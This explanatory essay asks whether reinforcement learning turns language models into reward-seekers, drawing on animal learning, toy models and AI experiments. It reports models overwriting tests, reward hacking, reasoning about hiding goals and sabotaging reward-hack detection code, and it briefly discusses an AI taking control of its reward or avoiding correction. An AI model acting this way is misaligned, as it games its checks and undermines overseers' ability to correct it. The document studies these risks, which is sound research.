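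The Brelands called this instinctive drift. It puzzled them because the new behaviour took effort and delayed the food, yet making the pigs hungrier did not stop it. Their evidence came from practical training without control groups, but William Timberlake and colleagues produced a similar effect in a laboratory in 1982. Rats that saw a ball bearing roll past before each food delivery began to seize and chew it, although the food would have come anyway. The bearing had apparently gained some of the attraction of food through reward, and the rats' feeding instincts determined what they did with it. The drift was therefore partly a result of learning from reward.

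Pigeons offer a stricter test, because an experimenter can withhold food whenever they perform the instinctive act. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit a key for a few seconds and then fed the pigeon, but if it pecked the key, the light went out and no food came. The pigeons still pecked in many of the trials and lost much of the food they could have had, a result that psychologists call negative automaintenance. A common explanation is that pigeons peck at things that signal food, whether or not pecking gets them any. In 2006 Federico Sanabria and colleagues found that cancelling the food did reduce pecking, so the consequences of pecking had some influence.

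The pigeons in this experiment wanted the food, but that was not enough to stop them pecking. A learner can therefore value a reward and still fail to act in the way that would get it. Someone who knew only the experiment's rule might wrongly conclude from the pecking that the pigeons didn't want the food.

An inherited bias can also affect what an animal learns about. Chicks that have imprinted on a box still shift their preference towards a stuffed jungle fowl on their second day. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn found the same preference in chicks that had never seen either object, as long as the chicks had been handled or had spent time in a running wheel in the dark. Damage to a small region of the forebrain removed what chicks had learned about a particular object but left their preference for hen-like shapes. Outside the laboratory, this preference keeps a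 chick looking at its mother, so it learns to recognise her.

### A strategy that starts at 1%

In simplified cases, one can calculate how much a starting tendency matters. Suppose the coding model tries to write a correct program in 99% of its answers. In the other 1%, it works out what the grader will accept and writes that. Because some of the tests are faulty, this reward-seeking strategy earns an average reward of, say, 0.9 instead of 0.8. How soon the strategy accounts for half of all answers depends on the learning rule.

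Let *p* be the share of answers that use the reward-seeking strategy and Δ the reward gap of 0.1. It is convenient to work with the log-odds, ℓ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about −4.6 when *p* is 1% and 0 when *p* is half. Under the simplest rule, with a learning rate of 1, the log-odds grow at the rate of the reward gap. The time to reach half from a starting share of *p*₀ is then

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\Delta,\qquad t=\frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

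A plain policy gradient behaves differently. Suppose that a single adjustable number in the model, its logit, equals ℓ. The average reward is 0.8 + Δ*p*, and its slope with respect to ℓ is Δ*p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\Delta\,p(1-p),\qquad t=\frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

| Starting share | Time to reach half if the log-odds grow at the reward gap | Time to reach half under a plain gradient on one logit |
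|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 46 | About 1,082 |
| 0.1% | About 69 | About 10,128 |

The plain gradient is slow because the model seldom uses a rare strategy. If the model writes eight programs for each request and compares them, only about 8% of the groups will include at least one reward-seeking answer when 1% of its answers are reward-seeking. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the groups will. The faster rule corresponds to natural policy gradient, which corrects for this.

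The choice of rule also affects which changes to training would help. Halving the reward gap, for example by repairing half the faulty tests, doubles the time in every case. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the time by only 1.5 under the faster rule, but by more than nine under the plain gradient. Work on a model's starting tendencies could therefore be very valuable or fairly unimportant, depending on the rule, and nobody knows which rule better describes the training of a large language model.

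A strategy that never appears cannot grow under either rule. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but training acts on the answers the model actually writes. If one answer in a million uses a strategy, that strategy has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 100,000 answers. It could still become more common without appearing, because the same weights produce many behaviours, and strengthening one can strengthen others that resemble it.

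If the two strategies earn equal rewards, Δ is zero and neither rule favours one over the other. This no longer holds once there is a worse strategy for both to replace, as the research group Geodesic shows in a toy model. Suppose the coding model fails in 90% of its answers and earns nothing for them. It succeeds in 6% because it is trying to help the user and in 4% because it is trying to score well, and both kinds of success earn 1. If each strategy has its own logit, the plain gradient initially raises the logit for helping by 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and the logit for scoring well by 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the wish to help accounts for about 92% of successes, up from 60%. If the wish to score well had started with the larger share, it would have gained the same advantage.

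The graders saw no difference between the two motives, and the success rate would have risen in the same way if their starting shares had been swapped. Geodesic simulated cases like this and found that models with different starting motives looked identical throughout training but behaved differently in new situations, where one motive led to failure. Under the faster rule, the two motives would have kept their original three-to-two ratio.

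A favourable start may also give only temporary protection. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and an exploit always works. If the exploit is rare enough initially, the model first learns to make honest attempts. With enough training it switches to the exploit, because this toy model always ends up at the strategy with the highest reward. Developers stop training at some point, so delaying the switch could still be enough.

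Chance also affects the outcome. When Geodesic based each update on a small sample of answers, runs that started from the same point ended up in different places, depending on which strategies came up in the first few steps. The group stresses that these simulations do not prove that language models behave this way. The simulations include only three strategies, and the details depend on how the model turns its logits into probabilities.

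### Traits that spread along with success

Training can also spread habits that earn no reward themselves. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this with the Price equation, geneticist George Price's 1970 formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. They treat a model's possible answers as the population.

Give each pair of a request *x* and an answer *a* a score *s* for some trait, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level *T* is the average score over the answers that the model tends to write. An update changes the probability of each pair from *P*ₜ to *P*ₜ₊₁, and ω is the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

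$$T_t=\mathbb{E}_t[s_t],\qquad \omega(x,a)=\frac{P_{t+1}(x,a)}{P_t(x,a)}$$

The average over the new answers equals the average over the old ones after weighting each by ω. The average of ω itself is 1, because probabilities add up to one both before and after the update. The change in the trait level is therefore

$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega s_{t+1}]-\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s_t)+\mathbb{E}_t[\omega\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)]$$

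The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The last term matters only if the score of a given answer changes. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it, so the last term is zero for traits like flattery.

For example, suppose that half of the coding model's programs begin with a cheerful comment. Of these programs, 80% pass their tests, compared with 40% of the rest, perhaps because the model adds comments on easier tasks. An update multiplies the probability of every passing program by 1.2 and the probability of every failing one by 0.7. Programs with a comment then become 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.1 times as common, so their share rises from 50% to 55%, even though the comments had no effect on the test results. Soubki and colleagues call such a habit a hitchhiker trait.

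The equation also covers the special cases above. If no answer has a trait, every score is zero, so the covariance is zero too. Two motives that earn equal rewards can still grow at different rates, as in Geodesic's example, because ω measures how much an answer's probability changes, not how much reward it earns.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, meaning here giving the answer that a user suggests. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they agreed with the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. They ran each condition three times, with 100 updates per run.

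To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked each model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They then compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another. At the end of training, hints had almost no influence on models in the control condition or on those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. But models followed almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs at 50% accuracy, two of three at 75%, and two of three at 90%.

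In one of the three runs at 50% accuracy, the model learned to follow the hints, even though always following them gives the right answer only half the time and the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The model could follow hints from the start, but it still had to learn the arithmetic. The other two runs avoided the problem, so early chance events may have mattered too.

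The Price equation accounted for the change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average in every condition. The equation is true by definition for any update, so the close match shows only that researchers can estimate its terms from samples of a model's answers, which could be useful for monitoring a training run. The equation doesn't explain why certain answers became more likely, and Soubki and colleagues point out that it cannot predict the effects of later updates.

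They also applied the equation to traits inside a network. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally became less active. The changes levelled off after three to five updates. A representation of the grader could in principle become more active in the same way if it was active when the model did well, whether or not it contributed to the success.

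### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In the worked example, the reward gap stayed the same. But a model that has just begun to handle dates will get better at it with practice, which may shrink the advantage of studying the grader. *Physics of RL* includes this improvement in a toy model with three main quantities. The skill gap is how much more a model earns when it reasons about reward than when it doesn't. Learnability is how quickly each approach improves with practice, and transfer is how far practice in one training environment carries over to others. The model also gets more practice at the approach it uses more often.

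With only one environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and the direct approach doesn't catch up in time. It can also become dominant without an initial advantage if it improves so quickly that it soon gains one.

When a model trains in many environments, transfer between them becomes important, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that in one environment reward-seeking starts at 1% of answers, and its log-odds grow at a rate equal to the reward gap. The gap starts at 0.1 and, as the model learns the task, falls to about 37% of its previous size every 20 time units. The log-odds then rise by a total of 0.1 × 20 = 2, which brings reward-seeking to only about 7% of answers.

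Suppose there are 21 such environments, and a tenth of every increase in one carries over to each of the others. The log-odds of reward-seeking in each environment then rise by 6 instead of 2, and reward-seeking reaches about 80%. But if skill at the tasks carried over equally well, the gap would close three times as fast and reward-seeking would again stop at 7%. In this calculation, having more environments favours reward-seeking only because reward-seeking transfers better than the skills it competes with.

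The simulations in *Physics of RL* are more elaborate and use environments that resemble one another to different degrees. As the environments became more varied, reward-seeking became more likely, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. More variety could offset a lower prior. In one version of the model, each tenfold drop in the prior multiplied the variety required by about the same factor.

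The toy model quantifies the argument that general motives gain strength on more tasks than narrow ones, but it assumes much of what critics of that argument doubt. It treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. The post calls the second assumption probably quite unrealistic, and suggests that relaxing it would make reward-seeking more likely.

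One commenter pointed out that the model leaves out the training needed to acquire skills, which matters if a reward-seeker still needs the ordinary skills for each task. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another thought that a motive tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. These objections all concern the size of the skill gap or how well each approach transfers, and experiments could measure both.

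*Physics of RL* sketches such an experiment. Researchers would first train a model on examples until it reasoned about reward fairly often, so that seeing the effect wouldn't take an enormous training run. They would then train copies on single environments and on mixtures of different sizes, and check whether the effect appears at a lower prior when the mixture is more varied.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework describes, in measurable quantities, the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team checked it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies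 that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

If developers add environments without adding computing power to train for longer, the model gets less practice in each one, so narrow habits have less time to develop. A general strategy still gets practice in every environment, but so does trying to do what the user wants. The outcome therefore also depends on which of the two the graders reward more and which the model starts with.

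### Changing the starting point

Developers can change a model's prior before reinforcement learning begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this deserves more attention, because reward can evaluate only the motivations a model tries out.

Changing what the model reads is one way to change its prior. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described Claude as often exploiting its rewards, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of a model exploiting its rewards. The researchers then trained copies of a pretrained model to predict one set or the other.

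Copies that had read about a cheating Claude became more sycophantic, reasoned more deceptively, and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless removed the most serious behaviour, including the overwriting, but some milder differences between the two groups survived certain kinds of later training. The documents therefore changed the models' inclinations even though nobody had rewarded the new behaviour.

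The experiment shows that text can change a model's starting tendencies, but not how much those tendencies matter after a long run of reinforcement learning with faulty graders. Judging by the toy models, that may depend on when training stops. It is also unclear how much ordinary pretraining text about cheating AI systems affects these tendencies, since the experiment's documents were far more concentrated than anything on the internet.

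In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments Anthropic had used, which they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. The documents made the model likely to try the tricks, and rewarding them when they worked reinforced them.

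As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned a reward. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

They then repeated the training using inoculation prompting, changing the instruction to tell the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to exploit them more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

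The exploits and the rewards were the same in both versions, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that pretraining had linked cheating with other bad behaviour. On this view, a model that cheats against its instructions is acting like a dishonest character, and training strengthens the whole character. A model that has permission can use the same exploit and still be honest and cooperative. As with Garcia and Koelling's rats, what the models learned depended on which things they already tended to connect.

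This experiment measured misbehaviour, not reward-seeking. The instruction draws attention to the tests, and it isn't clear whether that makes later reward-seeking more likely. Contrastive finetuning, which revealed o3's growing sensitivity to its grader, could help test this.

*Puria's Shortform* (2026) suggests being clearer about whether a change to training affects a model's actions or its motivations, and being humble about predicting the effects of changes aimed at motivations. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results are a good reason for both. Measuring only how often the models cheated would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

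### Four sources of bias

People may explain why a model did or didn't become a reward-seeker by citing "inductive bias", without saying where the bias came from. Pretraining data, network architecture, the optimiser and the mix of training environments can all contribute, and they call for different remedies.

The evidence is most direct for pretraining data, because Hu and colleagues changed only the documents and the models' behaviour changed. Pretraining data can affect how often a model thinks about graders, and it also affects what the model associates with pleasing them. Removing all discussion of graders to make reward-seeking rarer would change how often the model thinks about them but might not change those associations.

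A network's architecture determines which computations it can carry out easily. A model that writes out its reasoning has more room to consider its grader than one that must answer at once, though this difference also comes partly from training. The effects of data are easy to mistake for those of architecture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that standard image classifiers relied on texture more than shape, so they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on images with scrambled textures, it relied on shape instead. A test of how architecture affects reward-seeking would train two architectures on the same text with the same rewards.

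The optimiser is the method that turns rewards into changes in the weights. Its effects can be large in theory. In the worked example, the time was 46 units under one rule and 1,082 under another, with everything else the same. The number of answers per sample and the size of each update also matter, because small samples and large updates make the early steps more random. Geodesic expects the group-based methods that developers commonly use with language models to behave much like its toy model, but has not shown this for large models.

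The mix of environments determines how often reward-seeking is rewarded, how much the model can learn in each setting and how varied its experience is. Strictly, the reward gap is a property of the training signal, not of the model's biases. But when the rewards fit several goals equally well, the environments can still affect which goal the model learns, for example by making one of them easier to notice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features were an important influence on how the agents behaved there.

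Salience depends on the learner as well as the environment, as the rats and quail showed with the same blue, sour water. For a language model, a grader whose script is among the working files is much more salient than one that leaves no trace. Developers could therefore make a model less inclined to seek reward by hiding such clues, even if they could not correct every faulty test. But a model that has read enough about AI training may suspect there is a grader even without these clues.

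## Whether the lesson from animals carries over to AI

People who doubt that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers can appeal to the animal experiments. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Animals' learned attachments do not simply track reward.
2. This reflects how learning from reward works in general.
3. Models trained by reinforcement learning share the relevant features.
4. So such models will probably acquire context-bound dispositions and not a concern for reward.

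Step 1 is true if "reward" means food, since Harlow's monkeys clung to a cloth figure that had never fed them. But in the conclusion, "reward" means the signal that drives learning, which Harlow never measured in the monkeys' brains. If touching cloth produced a stronger signal than drinking milk, the monkeys' attachments tracked that signal closely.

The conclusion also leaves out the possibility that a model could come to care about a particular thing across many settings. Harlow's monkeys ran to the cloth figure in strange rooms, worked to see it and opened a lock to reach it. This looks more like caring about the figure itself than like a disposition tied to one context. If the animal results carry over to AI, they give at least as much reason to expect a coding model to care about working programs as to expect it to have a collection of habits.

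### Social drives as part of the reward function

Evolution built attachment, so the finding that it does not depend on who provides food may tell us about one specialised system and little about learning in general. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes what such a system might look like in *Social drives 1* (2025). He uses "reward" only for a signal inside the brain, so eating cheese may cause a reward, but the cheese itself is not one. Innate drives are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce this signal, and he thinks humans probably have dozens, several of them social. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. By these definitions, reward created a child's desire for her father's company, whether or not he ever fed her.

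It is hard to see how genes could build a drive towards a particular person. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out more or less random, and a steering subsystem, whose circuits the genes specify. A child's concept of her father forms in the learning subsystem, so the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent him.

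Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), shows how evolution might get around this:

1. A simple innate detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like, including boots and boxes.
2. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, that detector trains a second one to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at.
3. The second detector then stops learning for good.
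4. From then on, its output helps to produce reward when the gosling is near the object and looking at it, or planning to get there.

Experience therefore sets part of the gosling's reward function, and the gosling learns what to do through ordinary learning from reward. This would explain why young birds follow objects that never fed them, and it fits the finding that they will press a pedal to see a flashing light. Byrnes calls the sketch plausible but says he has not read the literature deeply enough to know if it is correct. Its third step looks too strict. It resembles Lorenz's claim that imprinting is irreversible, which later research contradicted, so a detector that learns more and more slowly would probably fit the evidence better than one that stops learning.

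If something like this is right, step 2 is doubtful, because the experiments would show what evolution put into the reward function of geese and monkeys, and a coding model has no equivalent unless its developers build one.

Byrnes's general view of learning from reward is close to the opposite of step 2. He holds that a desire lasts only while it matches a persistent pattern in the reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that continued learning pulls an agent's desires ever closer to its reward function, including the function's mistakes, and that the agent may eventually take control of the reward itself.

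He suggests that human compassion escapes this because the learning behind it is paused most of the time. People learn to recognise someone else's suffering when other people are physically present. When nobody is there, the learned detector still responds to thoughts of suffering but does not update. Someone can therefore feel bad about strangers on another continent without gradually learning that the strangers' suffering has no personal consequences.

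Byrnes writes about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, throughout its life, but most language models stop learning at release. He is also much surer of the division into two subsystems than of his proposed circuits for compassion, which he describes as speculative and oversimplified at best. His account is a good reason to doubt that attachment illustrates a general law, but it is not strong evidence for the opposite law.

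### The dispute over heritability

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory, which starts from a few crude innate rewards, makes the mind too much of a blank slate. Twin studies suggest, for example, that political values are about 40% heritable. The heritability of behavioural traits also tends to rise as people grow up, whereas Miller thought it should fall if genes only set up a few simple circuits before birth and experience then took over.

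Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that goes with genetic differences. In the simplest case, it is the genetic variance divided by the sum of the genetic and environmental variances:

$$h^2=\frac{V_G}{V_G+V_E}$$

Suppose a measure of political attitudes has a genetic variance of 4 and an environmental variance of 6, so its heritability is 40%. If everyone then had a similar upbringing and the environmental variance fell to 1, heritability would rise to 80%, even though nobody's genes or way of learning had changed. Moore and Shenk (2016) stress that these variances describe differences between individuals and have no relevance to how any one person develops. A heritability of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of a person's politics comes from their genes, and it doesn't show how genes affect political attitudes.

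Quintin Pope replied to Miller that shard theory is about mechanisms and does not predict any particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values.

Byrnes, also replying to Miller, proposed a way genes could influence learned values. He imagines Alice, whose innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who grows up without hearing any. She isn't authoritarian as a child, but when she comes across the arguments as an adult, they appeal to her. Across many people like Alice, the heritability of authoritarianism would increase with age even though everyone had learned their views.

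Miller still thought that shard theorists focused too much on what genes can hardwire and too little on which problems a value evolved to solve. He said that psychologists who assumed jealousy was simply learned had missed the differences between jealousy over sex and jealousy over resources.

Pope and Byrnes are right that heritable values are compatible with learning from reward. But Byrnes's reply weakens the argument from animals and people. The more human values depend on a rich reward function, the less we can infer from them about what a crude one would produce. Evolution produced dozens of drives, so a developer who supplies only a test score can't assume that an AI will learn equally rich values.

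### Self-stimulation and addiction

The rats that gave up food for electrical brain stimulation are hard to reconcile with step 2, because the current bypassed everything that normally causes reward. Drug addiction in people seems to pose the same problem.

Addiction is a more ambiguous case. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their theory that addictive drugs make the brain's dopamine systems more sensitive in some vulnerable people. These people want the drug more and more without enjoying it more. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* explains that cues are especially likely to trigger this wanting, and that it can persist for years after someone stops taking the drug. A former smoker might feel no urge for months, then badly want a cigarette outside a familiar bar.

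On this theory, people who are addicted want a particular drug, most strongly when something reminds them of it. They are not pursuing pleasure, and they need not know about any dopamine signal. This wanting is quite close to a context-bound disposition, even though a drug that acts directly on the reward system produced it. Imagining the drug can also trigger the wanting, so the "context" need not be a place.

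Animals don't always choose the drug, either. In many experiments it is the only reward on offer, but *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes one by Magalie Lenoir and colleagues in which rats chose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. After trying both several times, 94% preferred the sweet water, and the preference was consistent over 15 days.

In several studies, rats also took less heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine when they could choose to spend time with another rat. But in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol, whether they normally lived alone or in a group and whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger. The researchers could not explain the difference, though they noted that the earlier studies had delivered the drugs by another route.

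*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* connects the two kinds of reward. The researchers identified neurons that were active when rats spent time with young rats, then found that the rats would work to stimulate those neurons artificially. This supports Byrnes's view that company is itself rewarding, but a rat could like the company of young rats without being attached to any particular one.

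Direct access to reward can take over an animal's behaviour, but whether it does depends on the drug, the individual and the alternatives, so it is hard to draw a general law from these results. A coding model that found a way to edit its own score might behave like Olds's rats or like the 94% that preferred sweet water, and the animal evidence gives little reason to expect one over the other.

### Planned choice

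People can foresee that a drug will change what they want, though rats presumably don't. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Turner's robot does the same when it leaves its reward button alone. Byrnes considers such behaviour a strong default for advanced AI but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older. Its value also depends on the desires it protects, because an AI with harmful goals could use it to avoid correction.

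A weakness of shard theory as an account of human psychology is that people get many of their long-term aims from instruction, imitation and reasoning. The theory traces a baby's liking for juice to the reward that followed drinking it. But an adult may give up juice because a doctor has explained what sugar does to teeth, even if the adult has never had a bad experience after drinking it.

A shard theorist can reply that a health shard outweighs the juice shard. That describes the result of the conflict but doesn't explain how one conversation created the health shard or made it strong enough to win. This objection has limits, since diets would be easy if planning always controlled behavior. Still, shard theory explains reaching for the juice more convincingly than it explains deciding to stop.

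Shard theory also holds that values depend heavily on the order of a learner's experiences and relatively little on the structure of its brain. Yet a puppy and a child who grow up in the same house acquire very different values. Shard theorists could attribute this to different innate rewards, but then much of their explanation would again depend on the reward function.

This gap in the theory may matter more for language models than for babies. Past rewards may explain why the late version of o3 was sensitive to what its grader liked, but the model started keeping most of its promises because of documents it had read.

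### How a language model differs from an infant

Unlike an infant monkey, which has no concept of its reward circuitry, a language model has read about graders before it receives its first reward. The table lists the differences that matter most for step 3.

| | Infant animal | Language model | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the reward process | None | Extensive, from pretraining | Weakens it |
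| Source of reward | Brain circuits it cannot observe | Often explicit tests or written criteria | Weakens it |
| Variety of rewards | Many drives with different objects | One kind of score for many tasks | Weakens it |
| Starting tendencies | Inherited | Learned from text | Could go either way |
| Later learning | Continues through life | Usually stops at release | Makes dispositions more likely to last |

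A 2016 experiment by Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind shows why it matters what a learner can observe. They used a policy-gradient method, which has no planner and no concept of reward, to train a network with memory to choose between two levers. The levers gave rewards with different probabilities, which changed from one game to the next. The network received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input. After training, they fixed the network's weights and gave it new games. It tried both levers and settled on the better one, so it was adjusting to reward without further training.

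Suppose instead that a network receives no input and trains on a game in which the left lever always gives a reward. It will learn to choose left, and if its weights are then fixed, it will keep choosing left after the reward moves to the right lever. Similar training can produce a rigid habit or a policy that tracks reward, depending partly on whether the network receives its rewards as input and whether the best choice varies. Language models seldom receive their actual scores, but a coding agent may receive test results many times during a long task, and those can be nearly as informative.

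An infant's rewards also have less in common than a language model's. Milk, warmth and company satisfy different drives, and the infant cannot perceive the signal that they all produce. Evolution may even have provided many separate training signals for different parts of the cortex, an idea that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* dates to 2016. A language model gets the same kind of score for sorting dates, proving theorems and answering complaints, so either a concern for the grader or a general wish to help the user could raise its score on all of them.

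Pretraining strengthens the comparison with animals in one respect, because it gives a model something like inherited predispositions. A model may start reinforcement learning already inclined to act like a conscientious assistant, much as a chick starts out inclined to look at anything with a head.

But pretraining supplies concepts, and genes don't. Genes can't refer to a concept that the animal has yet to learn, which is why Byrnes's gosling needs a crude detector that boots can also trigger. The coding model, by contrast, can represent both a user who needs a working program and a grader who will check it before it receives any reward, and training can strengthen behaviour that relies on either concept. Evolution also kept predispositions that helped animals to survive and reproduce, whereas pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict text, so there is less reason to expect the predispositions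 it produces to be protective.

Step 3 is therefore weakest for models that understand their own training, which are the ones people worry about most. It is stronger for simple agents that can't understand their training, such as the one that ran past its coin.

### What each explanation would advise

The three explanations of the attachment record can still suggest things for developers to try. Suppose the coding model's developers discover halfway through training that some of the date-handling tests accept wrong answers.

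If infants cling to cloth because contact is the real reward, the lesson is to check what the training really rewards. Harlow separated milk from soft contact, and the developers could similarly separate correct programs from passed tests. They could write tasks in which the correct program fails the tests and see which program the model submits. They could also read a sample of high-scoring answers to find out what else those answers share, then repair the tests and continue training. These checks are sensible whatever explains attachment, but they can only separate things that somebody thought to separate. Also, if the model has become a reward-seeker, repairing the tests will improve its answers without changing its motive.

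If attachment follows special rules about timing and cues, repairing the tests may not be enough. The faults could have had most of their effect in the first days of training, when the model was still trying out different strategies. The developers might go back to a version saved before the model trained on the faulty tests, and put tasks with reliable graders first. They would also look at what the pretraining text associates with cheating and how the training instructions describe it. The evidence from language models supports examining these starting tendencies, since documents about a cheating Claude changed models' behaviour without any reward. There is much less evidence that models have anything like a gosling's sensitive period, and developers cannot learn from experiments on geese when it would occur.

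Functional autonomy suggests that a disposition may outlast the reward that produced it. If so, the developers should expect the model to keep exploiting date tests after the repair, and should check for this directly. Persistence could also be useful, because a model that had learned to be honest might stay honest through some later training with worse graders, as OpenAI's experiments on beneficial traits suggest.

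Byrnes doubts that learned behaviour usually persists in people. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he points out that parents' influence on how their children behave mostly fades once the children grow up, although regional accents and some phobias last. He thinks this is because adults keep trying new ways of living and stick with those that their own reward functions favour. A released model with fixed weights cannot learn this way. Even during training, a model will unlearn a trick only if training still includes tasks where it tries the trick and something else now scores better.

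Developers who liked a model's values might want to preserve them by stopping the updates that could change them. Byrnes takes this idea seriously but thinks that switching off those updates after a set time would be too crude. The values would depend on accidents of early training, and they might not be enough to determine what to do as the model's understanding grew. Suppose the coding model learned to serve its users when they were all people typing requests. If most requests later come from other AI agents, its old values may not determine whether an agent counts as a user, or whether the model should serve the person behind the agent.

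The disagreement with the most money at stake is over whether to repair the tests and continue training or go back to an earlier version. To help decide, the developers could train two copies of a smaller model, one with the faulty tests and then repaired ones, the other with sound tests throughout, and compare how often each cheats as training goes on. Repairing the tests is probably enough if the difference soon disappears, but going back may be worth the cost if it lasts. The developers could also introduce the faulty tests early for some copies and late for others to see whether timing matters.
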